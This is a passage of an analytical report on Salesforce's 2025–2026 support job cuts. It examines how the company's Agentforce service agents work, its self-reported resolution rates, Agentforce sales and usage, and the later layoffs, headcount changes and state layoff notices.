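Benioff's cost figures suggest a smaller effect than his staffing figures do. He told Kahn in a July interview that support costs had fallen by 17%. Shein (2025), in *Salesforce ‘Needs Less Heads,’ So It Cut 4,000 Jobs*, and Burleigh both put that figure next to the 4,000 jobs, although the interview took place several weeks before the podcast. Pay is usually the largest cost of a support team, so losing 44% of the staff should save much more than 17%. Besides the cost of running the agents, timing may explain part of the difference, if many people left over the summer or if the 17% compares costs over a longer period.

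In October, at Salesforce's annual Dreamforce conference, Benioff said that AI was saving about $100 million a year in customer service, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Customer Service Is Saving a Major Tech Company $100 Million Annually*. That is $25,000 for each of the 4,000 jobs, a quarter of the $100,000 per person implied by the finance chief's forecast in May.

There are innocent explanations for this gap too. Many of the 4,000 lost jobs may have been in countries with lower wages, or Benioff may have subtracted the cost of the agents to reach the $100 million in savings. But it is also possible that fewer than 4,000 jobs went because of AI.

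### Pressure from investors

In the week after the podcast, FastForward suggested instead that Salesforce cut support jobs because shareholders wanted higher profits, and that AI gave it a good way to present the decision. FastForward pointed to Starboard Value, one of the activist investors that had pressed the company to change in 2022 and 2023.

Starboard raised its Salesforce holding from 849,679 shares at the end of March 2025 to 1.3 million at the end of June, according to Herbst-Bayliss (2025), in *Activist Starboard buys more Salesforce stock after first demanding change in 2022*. It had already increased the holding by about half in the first quarter. Salesforce shares had lost nearly 30% since January. Starboard's chief executive, Jeffrey Smith, had said in late 2024 that the company still had room to become more efficient and profitable. The analyst Gil Luria wrote that new pressure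 could "unlock additional cost savings", according to Wolf (2025), in *Salesforce Stock Is Rising. An Activist Investor Boosts Its Stake*.

Starboard held 1.3 million of Salesforce's roughly 950 million shares, or about 0.14%, though FastForward called this "a big stake". An activist can have influence beyond its votes if larger shareholders agree with it, and in 2023 several activists had pushed Salesforce at once. However, there is no public evidence that Starboard asked for cuts to the support team in 2025. It later sold its whole holding, as Newsquawk's *Starboard 13-F* reported.

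News of Starboard's second-quarter purchases also came too late to have caused the reduction in support staff. Starboard disclosed them on 14 August, only two weeks before Benioff said that support had already shrunk to 5,000. Salesforce had started moving support staff into sales and account management by December 2024, according to Fortune (2024).

A broader version of the argument is stronger, because Salesforce was under pressure over its profit margins before it had AI agents. It had paid closer attention to margins since the activist campaign of 2023, as Fortune (2025) noted when reporting the February layoffs. On the September call, Benioff gave the operating margin, excluding some costs, as 34.3%, and Washington said that margins had risen for ten quarters in a row. The board had also approved another $20 billion for share buybacks. Washington described putting agents first as "a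 key driver of our own long-term margin expansion", so at least in her account, using AI and raising profits were part of the same plan.

When Bartlett asked whether agents were ultimately about cost optimisation, Benioff answered "No, definitely not", according to FastForward, and said that he had to try out the technology as its first customer. He also pointed to the neglected sales leads, where an agent could bring in revenue without replacing anyone. On the earnings call, however, he said that Salesforce had been able to reduce its "support heads", and in the same sentence he listed making more money and doing better for shareholders among the benefits.

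Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told FastForward that Salesforce needed to use agents in its own support because it could hardly sell them otherwise. He said employing fewer people might also make the company more profitable, as investors wanted. On this view, Benioff had reason to shrink the support team and talk about it even if the savings were modest. FastForward also found it interesting that he gave the interview days before the quarterly results, when executives usually avoid the press. If he hoped to lift the share price, he did not succeed, as the shares fell 5% in after-hours trading on 3 September. GeekWire attributed the fall to a revenue forecast that disappointed investors.

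The two explanations are compatible. Salesforce could hardly have cut nearly 4,000 support jobs and kept customers about as satisfied without AI agents that could handle a large share of their questions. But it could instead have kept the staff and answered difficult cases faster, or held headcount steady as ServiceNow did. The push for higher margins helps explain why it chose a smaller team.

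## How Salesforce's support agents work and how well they have performed

AI agents could reduce the need for support staff only by handling problems that would otherwise take up employees' time. Salesforce has published many figures about the agents on its help site, but it measured nearly all of them itself, and some are inconsistent with one another.

### From a question to an answer

Salesforce says its help site gets more than 60 million visits a year and its support team still receives about two million requests. For example, a customer who runs the Salesforce system at a small company might find that a nightly data import has stopped working. She can log in to the help site and type a question, or phone the support line, where Agentforce now answers as well.

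Before the language model writes an answer, the software searches for relevant material. Salesforce says the sources include help articles, product documentation, the customer's past cases and the products her company has bought. The software then gives the model a prompt containing her question and the material it found. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets the model use current documents as well as what it learned in training. The answer can still be wrong if the search returns an outdated article or one about a different product.

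The model then chooses what to do. An Agentforce agent has "topics", or types of request, and "actions" it can take, such as looking up a record or opening a support case. Stack Overflow (2025) explains that the model reasons in steps and can explain each action. If the customer adds that the import failed just after she changed a password, the model takes this into account and may choose a different action. A developer would have had to plan for that turn in the conversation with an older chatbot, but Agentforce agents do not need such a plan, according to CX Today's *What Is Agentforce, and How Does It Work?*.

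Other software limits what the model may do. Salesforce's *How Agentforce Works* describes a "Trust Layer" that controls how the agent retrieves data, screens for abusive language and logs the agent's actions. For important decisions, a company can also write fixed rules in ordinary code. For example, the model might recognise that the customer wants to give a colleague access to her company's account, while a rule checks whether she is allowed to.

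If a customer needs a person, the agent can open a case, start a live chat or schedule an appointment. It passes on the whole conversation so the customer does not have to explain the problem again. Salesforce says in *Help Agent* that customers who need a support engineer now reach one 22% faster.

Routing software then sends the case to the right employee. Salesforce sells a product called Omni-Channel that assigns cases by employees' skills and workloads and lets supervisors watch the queues. Benioff was probably referring to it when he spoke of an "omnichannel supervisor" in August 2025. In early 2026 Salesforce launched Agentforce Contact Center, which combines phone calls, chats, customer records and AI agents in one system. The routing rules affect how many staff the company needs, because they determine which problems go straight to an expert, but Salesforce's accounts of its help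 site are mostly about the AI agent.

### Why Salesforce added fixed rules

A language model produces a likely response, so its answers to the same question can vary. That is good enough for explaining how to build a sales report, but less suitable for deciding a refund, where the same facts should always lead to the same result.

Holmes and McLaughlin reported in *Salesforce Executives Say Trust in Large Language Models Has Declined* (December 2025) that the company's leaders had become less confident in these models. Sanjna Parulekar, a senior vice president of product marketing, said, "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago," according to The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models*. She blamed the models' randomness and their tendency to ignore specific instructions.

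The models began to skip instructions when Salesforce gave them more than eight, according to Wallstreetcn's *Illusions" affect "reliability"! Salesforce executives say "trust in large models has declined* (2025). Even a model that followed each instruction 98% of the time would follow all ten instructions in a list only about 82% of the time, if its lapses were independent. Salesforce also had trouble with "drift", in which an agent loses track of its task after a customer asks about something else. An agent collecting details of a fault might answer a question about prices and never return to the fault.

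Program code does not skip steps when the list is long, so the language model works out what the customer wants and fixed logic carries out the critical actions, according to Salesforce's *In 2025, AI Grew Up* (2025). The company considered it an oversimplification to say that it was losing faith in the models, Morgan reports in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?*. But it did not dispute that models need limits, and its own article called their unpredictability "a liability" in core business operations.

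The Australian online retailer Kogan first used a customer service bot that followed fixed rules and resolved only about 6% of inquiries, according to iTnews' *Kogan taps AI agent to handle customer service*. Kogan then rebuilt the bot with Agentforce. About 60% of its customers' requests are about where an order is. A language model can recognise that question in almost any wording, and ordinary software can then fetch the answer from the order system.

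This design saves less labour than a model that could safely run a whole support desk, because employees have to write the rules, test them and update them whenever a policy changes.

### What counts as resolved

Salesforce counts a conversation as resolved if it ends without being handed to a person. The customer does not have to confirm that the agent solved the problem, which the company tracks separately. A conversation can therefore count as resolved when the customer gets a useless answer and gives up. Only customers who leave before asking anything count as "abandons".

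Salesforce measured all the rates in the table. The first comes from its *Lessons from 500,000 Agentforce Customer Conversations* (2025), and Benioff gave the September 2025 figure on an earnings call.

| Date | Conversations so far | Resolved | Where Salesforce gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| About April 2025 | More than 500,000 | 84% | Salesforce, six-month review |
| Early July 2025 | More than 1 million | About 85% | Salesforce, article on early lessons |
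| September 2025 | 1.4 million | 77% | Earnings call |
| Around the turn of 2026 | 2.6 million | 63% | Salesforce, article on its workforce |
| June 2026 | 4.3 million | 70% | Salesforce, product launch |
| Later in 2026 | More than 5 million | More than 63% | Salesforce, case study |

The resolution rate fell from about 85% to 63% in roughly half a year, and Salesforce gave no reason when it published the lower number. The agent may have received harder questions as Salesforce gradually expanded it from a 200-user pilot to more customers. Salesforce may also have changed how it calculates the rate. At some point it began to record separately the customers who ask for a person straight away. If it had earlier left them out of the calculation and later included them, the rate would have dropped even if the agent's answers stayed the same.

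The resolution rates in the last two rows cannot both be averages since launch that use the same definition of "resolved". If they were, the agent would have resolved only 20% of the 700,000 conversations in between, because 70% of 4.3 million is about 3 million and 63% of 5 million is 3.15 million. Perhaps the 70% described recent weeks, or Salesforce updated the number of conversations in its case study but not the rate. Salesforce (2026) was careless with these figures elsewhere too. In April 2026 it wrote that the agent had reached 2.6 million conversations "a few months" after an early 2025 launch, although the agent had only passed 1 million in July 2025.

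The share of conversations that agents passed to people was probably close to the share they did not resolve, which was about 15% in July 2025, 37% around the turn of the year and 30% in June 2026. Escalations to humans also rose across the businesses in a Salesforce study of Agentforce use, from 22% in the first quarter of 2025 to 32% in the second. Salesforce attributed this to agents becoming better at recognising when a customer needed a person. If so, a lower resolution rate can go with better service. A later study by Salesforce (2026) found that escalation rates held steady up to April 2026.

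Salesforce now has a commercial reason to define "resolved" more strictly. It charges customers for each resolution by the packaged version of its help-site agent, which it announced on 25 June 2026, according to Dotson (2026) in *Salesforce launches Help Agent to simplify AI customer service deployment*. Customers pay nothing if the person asks for a human or gives negative feedback. *Salesforce’s new prepackaged service agent gets progressive disclosure right* puts the price at $2 per resolution and advises buyers to get the definition in writing, because a seller paid per resolution has an incentive to count generously. The obvious difficulty is how to count people who leave without giving feedback.

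### What the agents changed for the support team

By Salesforce's count, its AI agents have handled a growing share of support conversations. Some months after Benioff gave equal numbers for agents and people, agents had handled 2.2 million conversations, compared with 1.5 million for human engineers, according to Salesforce's *5 Lessons We Learned Building the World’s First Agentic Enterprise*. By May 2026, agents had handled 4 million inquiries, double the human volume, according to Fisher's *Salesforce’s AI Agents Are Now Outworking Its Human Support Teams* (2026).

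Many of the agents' conversations replaced a web search rather than a call to an engineer. In mid-2025 VentureBeat reported that the agents resolved 84% of queries, yet support cases had fallen by only 5%. If the team would normally have received two million cases a year, a 5% fall over nine months means about 75,000 fewer cases. The agents resolved some 840,000 conversations over the same period, about 11 times the drop in cases.

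The agents' true effect may have been larger than the 5% drop in cases, because Salesforce's customer base was growing and cases might have risen without them. The fall may also have been steeper towards the end of the nine months. Even so, a 5% drop does little to explain the loss of about 4,000 support jobs by late August. The agents could account for most of that reduction only if they also made the remaining cases much quicker to handle, or if the number of cases fell sharply over the summer. Salesforce has claimed in general terms that cases are quicker to handle, saying that agents take routine tasks off the team, but it has not published how long its engineers spend on a case.

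Benioff said AI was saving $100 million a year in customer service, but this figure has a similar weakness. Salesforce attributes the savings partly to "freeing up our staff to handle complex cases". If the figure includes the value of that staff time, Salesforce's support budget did not fall by the full $100 million.

In 2026 Salesforce still said that customers were about as satisfied with its AI agent as with human support staff, and in mid-2026 it reported a score of 4.7 for the agent, presumably out of 5. It asks for the score at the end of the conversation, so customers who have already left in frustration are less likely to answer.

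### What Salesforce learned from testing its agent

The company's most informative measure may be its test of answer quality, because customers who leave without complaining don't raise the score. Zachary Stauber, who leads the team that evaluates the help-site agent, has described the test in detail. His team collects common problems from case logs, web searches and customer feedback and turns them into realistic but invented questions. Support engineers and product experts then write what a good answer to each must contain. Software asks the live agent these questions, and a language model passes an answer only if it is relevant, correct and complete.

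Stauber reports that the agent passed 60% of the time in October 2025 and 76% in a later test. A failed answer may have been incomplete rather than wrong. Employees review the failures and sort them by type, such as answers about the wrong product, factual errors and messages that the agent found nothing. They have also found "false failures", which are correct answers that were marked as failures.

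This improvement is more convincing than a rise in the resolution rate would be, because the team controls the questions. But Salesforce used its own product as the judge, and the set of questions grew from about a hundred to several hundred, so the later test was not quite the same as the first. The test also covers only the agent's first answer, while real customers often need several. Stauber plans to score whole conversations, noting that one good answer cannot make up for a series of bad ones.

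Salesforce has been fairly open about its early mistakes. It built hundreds of agents at first, but many duplicated each other or went unused, so it concentrated on a few with a clear business purpose. It found that overlapping articles on its help site made answers less relevant, so it prioritized the best material instead of adding everything. Its sales agent's first emails were too generic to interest anyone. According to VentureBeat, the most valuable lesson was to teach the support agents to apologize.

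The testing also created work for people. Stauber wanted to double the size of his evaluations team and recruited support engineers, whose knowledge of the products helped them judge the agents' answers. Salesforce has not said how many people moved into such jobs, but those jobs should be subtracted from any total of jobs the agents replaced.

### How the agents compare with rivals

Much of the evidence used to promote service agents comes from the companies that sell them. Salesforce advertises its help site as the leading "agentic help solution", citing an August 2025 study that it commissioned from the research firm Futurum. In 2026 it introduced Koa, a language model for customer-management tasks. Salesforce's *Announcing Koa* reports that the model matches or beats leading rivals with a third of the errors, on a benchmark that Salesforce built. The tasks include routing a support case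 and scheduling a follow-up, which are more like office work than talking with an annoyed customer.

Salesforce bought Fin, an AI customer service company, in September 2026. According to CX Foundation (2026), Fin's Apex model resolved 73.1% of customer queries, compared with 71.1% for both OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and 69.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The three competing models have since been superseded. These differences are small compared with the swings in Salesforce's own resolution rate, which suggests that the choice of model matters less than the questions customers ask and how a company counts resolved queries.

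Fin's resolution rate rose in June 2026 when the company stopped counting conversations in which its agent had no opportunity to answer, but the number of resolutions stayed the same, according to Wonderchat, which also sells AI support software. When the purchase closed in September, Salesforce (2026) gave Fin's average resolution rate as 76%. Comparing that figure with the 63% or 70% from the help site doesn't show that Fin is better, because the customers and the definitions differ.

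On the earnings call of 2 December 2026, Robin Washington said that Fin had gone live on Salesforce's help site in 16 days and now handled all the site's traffic, according to the automated summary in MarketBeat's *What Salesforce (CRM) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*. The earlier resolution rates therefore describe an agent that no longer serves the site, but they are still the relevant ones for the support jobs that disappeared in 2025.

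### Sales and use of Agentforce

In November 2025 Business Insider reported that Salesforce's customers were making little use of Agentforce. The company's own figures from around that time were consistent with this. Salesforce had 18,500 Agentforce customers and more than $540 million in annual recurring revenue from its agent products, according to VentureBeat, but counted only about 9,500 paid deals. Many of the 18,500 were probably still trying the product for free. Salesforce Ben put Agentforce users at 12% of all Salesforce customers and said a minority of those users may well account for most of the activity.

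Annual recurring revenue then grew 205% in a year to reach $1.2 billion by May 2026, according to CXM's *Salesforce’s AI Agents Now Handle Double the Volume of Its Human Ones*. But analysts at KeyBanc wrote that "Agentforce, as a product, just isn't there" and that customers' data was too disorganised for useful AI work, as MarTech's *Salesforce’s woes underline marketing’s agentic AI problems* reported. Benioff dismissed KeyBanc's report as a "bad call". TechRadar's *Salesforce AI agent platform hasn't delivered meaningful growth two years after launch* covered research that found Salesforce's partners were not seeing the same surge in revenue.

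Both sides could be right, because recurring revenue measures what customers have agreed to pay, not how much they use the product. Salesforce had said it would report Agentforce's recurring revenue only at milestones, and in December 2026 it left the figure out of its quarterly results for the first time in five quarters, according to The Business Times' *Salesforce gives outlook that misses estimates, fuelling malaise* (2026).

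Salesforce measures use of its agents in "agentic work units", which it introduced around the start of 2026. One unit is a discrete task that an AI agent has completed, such as resolving a case, according to the consultancy Cyntexa. Salesforce (2026) reported 7.2 billion units for the quarter to October 2026 and 15.2 billion since it began counting, which leaves 8 billion up to the end of July. CXM gave 3.8 billion as the total up to April, which would mean 4.2 billion from May to July. The Miami Herald described the 3.8 billion as a single quarter's work, but that would imply a steep drop in the following quarter, so CXM is probably right.

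On CXM's reading, use grew by about 70% in one quarter. That is strong evidence that customers were using Agentforce after buying it, though the October figure also includes agents from Fin and Qualified, another company Salesforce bought in 2026. Salesforce did not say how many units those agents contributed.

Work units don't measure human labour. An agent that looks up an order, changes an address and closes the case might produce several units in one conversation, while a person might have done all of that in two minutes. Other units may represent work that nobody did before, such as following up Salesforce's neglected sales leads.

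Almost all of this activity also takes place at other companies. Salesforce's help site handles tens of thousands of conversations a week. Even 100,000 a week, at ten units each, would come to 13 million units a quarter, less than 0.2% of the total. Agentforce's total usage and sales therefore don't show how many support jobs it has replaced at Salesforce itself.

High success rates at other companies don't show how many jobs the agents replaced either. Smarsh, which helps banks and other regulated businesses keep records of their communications, reported that its Agentforce agent handled 72% of customer sessions without a person. There were only 405 sessions in three months, and the company has 185 support representatives. If a person would have needed an hour for each of the roughly 290 sessions the agent handled, it saved about half of one full-time job.

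## January to July 2026: cuts in several teams while the total workforce grew

The known job cuts of early 2026 mostly affected marketing, product, engineering and administrative staff rather than customer support, where Salesforce's AI agents had taken on the most work. Yet the company had more employees in January 2026 than a year earlier, mainly because it had bought Informatica.

### The cut at the start of the year

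On 9 February 2026 Business Insider reported that Salesforce had cut fewer than 1,000 jobs in marketing, product management, data analytics and Agentforce. According to Telecom Live's *Salesforce lays off nearly 1,000 employees in early 2026* (2026), the number came from one person familiar with the matter, and the list of departments came from LinkedIn posts and conversations with two employees. *Salesforce Lays Off Nearly 1,000 Employees in Early 2026 Cuts* (Semjonova, 2026) also lists the team behind Heroku, a service on which developers run their applications. Reuters could not verify the report, and Salesforce did not immediately answer its questions, according to DigiBangla Tech's *Salesforce Cuts Jobs as AI Adoption Accelerates* (2026).

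"Fewer than 1,000" is an upper limit, although several headlines reported it as "nearly 1,000". The company's accounts suggest a lower number. Salesforce's *Form 10-Q* (2026) shows $80 million in restructuring charges for February to April, up from $36 million a year earlier. Salesforce's 2023 plan implied a cost of about $175,000 per departing employee, and at that rate $80 million would cover about 460 people. This estimate is rough because some of the cost may have been recorded in the previous quarter or spent on offices.

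Outlook Business dates the cut to January, while most reports say early February. Both may be partly right, since Semjonova places the cut in February but writes that departing employees had begun posting on LinkedIn in January. The month affects the headcount figures because the company's total for 31 January still includes anyone who left after that date.

Business Today's *Salesforce cuts nearly 1,000 jobs as AI push reshapes operations* (2026) linked the cut to AI in its headline, and Telecom Live followed the news with Benioff's remark about 4,000 support jobs. Neither gave an example of an AI agent taking over a laid-off employee's work. People Matters reported leadership changes that may matter more. Five senior leaders had left since December, and Salesforce had appointed or promoted six executives, some of them in marketing and Agentforce. Marketing and Agentforce both lost jobs,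 and new managers often reorganise the teams they inherit. The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial, as is the evidence that AI led to the cuts.

### Was the March notice part of the same cut?

On 2 March Salesforce gave notice of 51 permanent layoffs at its San Francisco headquarters, effective 1 May, according to CaliforniaWarn's *Salesforce Layoffs*, a page that tracks state filings. Salesforce had carried out two rounds of layoffs by the end of June if these were the Californian part of the earlier cut, and three if they were separate. If they were separate, the August layoffs were the fourth round of the year.

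The main reason to link the 2 March notice to the earlier cut is that no other notice could cover that cut. By mid-June, Layoff Tracker listed only one other Salesforce notice for 2026, dated 8 June. California law required a notice if at least 50 people at headquarters lost their jobs in the earlier cut. Salesforce could have told them in early February, notified the state on 2 March and kept them on the payroll until 1 May, exactly 60 days after the notice.

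But that would have been unusual for Salesforce. In September 2025 and June 2026, it filed about 60 days before the jobs ended, and news of the layoffs came out at about the same time. If it did the same here, the 51 people learned of their layoffs in early March, several weeks after their colleagues. LayoffCheck's *Salesforce Layoffs* lists the February and March cuts as separate events, but this is weak evidence that they were separate, because the February entry comes from Business Insider's article and such a site may create a new entry for each source.

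The first cut may also have eliminated fewer than 50 jobs at headquarters. About 10,000 Salesforce employees, roughly one in eight, worked in San Francisco in 2024. If Salesforce had spread 460 cuts evenly, the city would have lost about 58 jobs, so the actual number could easily have been above or below the threshold. Job titles might resolve this, but CaliforniaWarn lists the departments in the March notice as "Unknown". The number of rounds before August is therefore uncertain.

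### The June notice and the severance terms

The notice of 8 June covered 86 jobs in San Francisco: 63 in technology and product, 21 in general administration and two in sales and distribution. Hoodline's *Salesforce Sneaks In Third Round Of S.F. Job Cuts At Tower HQ* (2026) repeats this breakdown from the San Francisco Chronicle. According to Outlook Business, the cuts affected people working on Agentforce, MuleSoft and Marketing Cloud, but did not directly affect the core Agentforce team.

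Together, the September 2025 and June 2026 notices covered 348 jobs in San Francisco, only six of them in sales. This fits Benioff's statements that Salesforce still needed salespeople, but it does not explain why the company needed fewer people in product and administration.

Salesforce had just celebrated $1 billion in annualised Agentforce revenue when it made the June cuts. NDTV Profit (2026) saw a paradox in this timing, but a company can sell a product successfully and still move money away from some of the teams around it. The cuts were probably not a sudden decision. On the earnings call of 27 May, Robin Washington said that the forecast for operating margin, counting all costs, was now 20.6%, and that the change was largely due to higher restructuring costs (Salesforce, 2026, transcript). She did not mention AI as a reason for those costs.

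Severance for US employees depended on rank, length of service and age. Directors and senior directors received 13 weeks of base pay, and senior managers and everyone below them received nine. Salesforce added three weeks for each year of service, rounding partial years up, to a maximum total of 26 weeks. Employees aged 60 or over received four more weeks, up to a total of 30. The company also provided six months of continued health coverage, or 12 months for those 60 or over.

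A manager who had been at Salesforce for four and a half years would therefore get 24 weeks' pay (9 + 5 × 3). Oracle's terms, four weeks plus one for each year of service, would give the same person eight or nine weeks. Outlook Business called Salesforce's package more generous than those of several other technology companies, but Block, a payments company, offered 20 weeks plus one for each year. Block's formula would have given Salesforce employees under 60 and below director level at least as many weeks as Salesforce's did, whatever their length of service.

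### Headcount with and without Informatica

Salesforce's headcount rose by 9% in fiscal 2026. Its *Form 10-K* (2026) lists 83,334 employees on 31 January 2026. The company completed its purchase of Informatica on 18 November 2025 (Salesforce, 2025), so that count should include the employees who joined through the purchase. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* (2026) on Salesforce's employee data includes the company's note that it adds employees from the date of an acquisition.

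Informatica had 5,200 employees at the end of 2024, according to Stocknear's *Informatica Inc. (INFA)*. Subtracting them leaves a much smaller increase.

| | Employees |
|---|---|
| Salesforce, 31 January 2025 | 76,453 |
| Salesforce, 31 January 2026 | 83,334 |
| Increase | 6,881 (9.0%) |
| Informatica, end of 2024 | 5,200 |
| Increase without Informatica | 1,681 (2.2%) |

The 2.2% is an estimate. Informatica's headcount may have changed in the eleven months before the sale, and Stocknear lists only 2,400 employees at the end of 2023. Informatica is unlikely to have more than doubled in a year, so the two figures may measure different things. If the true figure was closer to 2,400, the rest of Salesforce grew by almost 6%. Salesforce also made other acquisitions during the year, and subtracting their employees would lower the estimate.

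The rest of Salesforce shrank only if Informatica and the other acquisitions together brought in more than 6,881 people. That is possible, but only if some of the other acquisitions were also sizeable. Most likely, the company grew slightly even without counting the staff it acquired, despite cutting thousands of support jobs.

Revenue grew much faster than the workforce, by 10%. Excluding Informatica's staff and its few weeks of revenue, revenue per employee rose by roughly 7%, compared with about 4% the year before. AI could explain this by letting each employee do more, but so could higher prices or better sales.

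### "We're not hiring more engineers"

On the May earnings call, Benioff described where the company was growing. Brad Zelnick, an analyst at Deutsche Bank, had asked how growing use of Salesforce's AI products would turn into revenue, and why gross margins had not fallen although the company was processing much more AI text. As part of his answer, Benioff said that Srini Tallapragada, the head of engineering, had about 15,000 engineers and that the number had been "mostly flat" for about two years.

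He gave AI as the reason, saying "we have been using AI to create more efficiency for our engineers". He said new coding agents had made the effect "even more dramatic" that year. "We're not hiring more engineers. We're not hiring more GA," he said, meaning general and administrative staff. He called this "a key part of our margin story".

The answer had little to do with gross margin, which is the revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service. Salesforce reports research and development separately, as an operating expense, so holding down the number of engineers mainly helps its operating margin.

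Headcount was growing mostly in sales, under the chief revenue officer, Miguel Milano. Benioff said AI agents could screen potential customers and provide service, but were "not exactly" selling and communicating as people do. "In sales we still scale because there's so many different parts of the market," he said.

His own figures support this distinction. Agents followed up 220,000 leads from February to April and generated $42 million in possible deals, or "pipeline". Even if all of these deals had closed, they would have equalled only about 0.4% of the quarter's revenue. But agents had taken over some sales work. Salesforce's *FY26 Stakeholder Impact Report* describes junior salespeople moving towards customer success while agents do research and screen leads.

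The expansion in sales began before these statements. In May 2025 Salesforce had 13,000 account executives, its main salespeople, 14% more than a year earlier, according to CRN's *Salesforce Q1 Earnings*. It expected growth to reach 22% by the end of the year, which would mean around 2,500 more people than in May 2024. If support lost 4,000 jobs within fiscal 2026 and the company grew by 1,681 excluding Informatica, its other departments must have added about 5,700 people. The new account executives would make up less than half of that. Perhaps Salesforce also hired many other sales staff, or some of the support jobs were cut before fiscal 2026 began.

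The figure of 15,000 engineers doesn't match the 13,000 Benioff gave in December 2024, and it is also unclear whether it includes the engineers who presumably joined from Informatica. If it does, Salesforce's original engineering team shrank, and if it doesn't, the total was no longer flat.

He had also told an interviewer that Salesforce hired no new engineers in fiscal 2026 because coding agents met its needs, according to People Matters' *Is AI replacing engineers?*. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with a flat headcount, because some engineers leave every year. Either Salesforce replaced them with people from other departments and acquired companies, or Benioff meant that it had not increased the number of engineering jobs.

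### How AI can reduce hiring without layoffs

A growing company usually hires engineers both to replace those who leave and to handle additional work. If AI tools let each engineer do more, the company can first stop hiring for additional work, then stop replacing people who leave, and lay people off only if it still has too many engineers. Many job seekers may therefore miss out on jobs before the company lays anyone off.

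Suppose Salesforce starts a year with 15,000 engineers, 1,200 of them leave, and the workload grows by 10%. The last two figures are illustrative because the company doesn't publish them.

| Extra work each engineer can do with AI | Engineers needed at year-end | New hires | Layoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16,500 | 2,700 | 0 |
| 10% | 15,000 | 1,200 | 0 |
| 20% | 13,750 | 0 | 50 |

With a 10% gain, headcount stays flat and the company hires 1,500 fewer people than it otherwise would. Headcount also stays flat if AI adds nothing and the amount of work does not grow. In both cases, Salesforce would need 15,000 engineers and hire 1,200 to replace those who left, so an outsider could not tell which case was true from headcount and hiring figures alone.

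One of Salesforce's customers described the same effect on the May call. James Schenck, who runs the US credit union PenFed, said it had 76 AI agents working alongside its staff and could handle more business with the same number of people. "We're not losing employees," he said. Salesforce had chosen him to speak to investors, so his experience may not be typical, but it shows that a company can use AI to increase its capacity instead of cutting jobs.

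Choosing between the two explanations for flat headcount requires knowing how much more the engineers produced. Washington said that coding tools had let Salesforce ship twice as many features and twice as much code as a year earlier, with fewer defects. If the number of engineers was flat, this is good evidence that the tools made them faster. But each engineer did not necessarily do twice as much useful work, because features vary in size and more code is not always better. Salesforce also kept 15,000 engineers and evidently used much of the gain to build more software, so a large increase in productivity need not lead to an equally large fall in hiring.

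The company's estimates for Slackbot, an AI assistant for its own employees, suggest a smaller effect across the whole workforce. On the call, Washington said Slackbot was saving 3.8 million hours a year, equal to about 1,900 full-time jobs. Milano put the gain at around 3% of the company's productivity, or about 2,500 jobs. Salesforce's impact report gives 138,000 hours a week, which would be over 7 million a year, nearly twice Washington's figure. Even the lowest estimate, in jobs, is more than the 1,681 employees Salesforce added, excluding those from Informatica. But an employee who saves half an hour a day may spend it on work that the company would never have hired anyone to do.

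The timing of the engineering freeze also weakens Benioff's explanation. If the number of engineers had been flat for two years, it levelled off around May 2024, before Salesforce launched Agentforce and well before the coding agents he called dramatic. Better tools cannot explain why growth stopped, though they may explain why the number stayed flat. Salesforce was already trying to raise its profit margins when growth stopped.

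Other technology companies were also hiring fewer engineers. Burleigh (2026), in *As AI slashes white-collar jobs*, cites an Indeed analysis that found 49% fewer openings for software engineers in early 2025 than in early 2020. Much of that fall probably reflects the end of the pandemic hiring boom. But by 2026, openings were up 11% on the year before, according to Citadel Securities. If Salesforce kept its engineering team flat while others resumed hiring, a weak industry is less likely to be the reason, which makes AI a somewhat better explanation. The shift into sales was also common, with about 66% of companies selling online software planning to increase sales hiring in 2025.

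Salesforce's spending only partly supports Benioff's account. From February to April 2026, the company spent 11% more on research and development than a year earlier, while sales and marketing costs rose by 10% and revenue by 13%. If it was adding salespeople but no engineers, one might expect sales costs to have risen faster than research costs. However, Informatica's staff, pay rises and AI tools could all have raised research costs, and job cuts in marketing may have held down sales and marketing costs.

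## August 2026: the 133 jobs and what the filings say

On Wednesday 5 August 2026, Salesforce gave notice of 133 permanent job cuts, 74 at its San Francisco headquarters and 59 in Seattle and Bellevue, all taking effect on 5 October. Some of the jobs were in engineering. Ten weeks earlier, in May, Benioff had told investors that the company was not hiring more engineers.

### The two notices

LayoffTracker's *Salesforce Inc* (2026) gives the same dates for both notices. The dates are 61 days apart, one day more than either state requires. The Washington layoffs were at two offices, on 108th Avenue in Bellevue and North 34th Street in Seattle, according to KIRO 7. GeekWire reported that they included jobs at Tableau, the Seattle company that Salesforce bought in 2019 for $15.7 billion.

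Salesforce may have had to notify Washington only because the state's law now counts layoffs at several sites together. The threshold is 50 jobs, and the 59 cuts were split between two offices, so each office may have fallen short alone. The company may also have filed to be safe, since the Washington Employment Security Department's *When Washington's version of the WARN Act applies* advises employers to report a layoff when in doubt. With ten fewer cuts in Washington, it would not have needed to file there. Its June cuts in the state may have fallen below the threshold. Business Insider reported cuts in both Washington and California that month, but LayoffTracker's *Salesforce Inc layoffs in 2026* (2026), compiled before the August notices, lists only Californian filings.

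Salesforce wrote in the Washington notice that "the worksites will not be closed in their entirety", which leaves open whether it was closing whole teams. The Next Web's *Salesforce is cutting 133 more jobs. The filings don’t mention AI* (2026) describes the filing as stressing that the layoffs did not stem from relocation or contracting out, but the state requires every employer to say whether either was a cause.

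The cuts included senior staff. GeekWire listed software engineers, technical support engineers, product management directors, incident commanders (who run the response when a service fails) and leaders in marketing and sustainability. The Next Web added a senior vice president of software engineering and gave the sustainability leader's rank as vice president. KIRO 7's shorter list mentioned product managers and marketing roles without their rank, which makes the cuts sound more junior than they were. IBTimes UK said the cuts across the two states fell on engineering and management roles.

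These reports do not include the number of people with each title. Washington publishes the notices for download with job titles, according to the Washington Employment Security Department's *Gov. Ferguson signs updated mass layoff notice requirements into law*, but the press named only examples. The Next Web wrote that the roles lean heavily towards engineering, which is true of the titles it lists, but the number of people per title may vary widely. There was presumably only one senior vice president of software engineering on the list, while there may have been dozens of ordinary software engineers.

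### Cuts that employees reported

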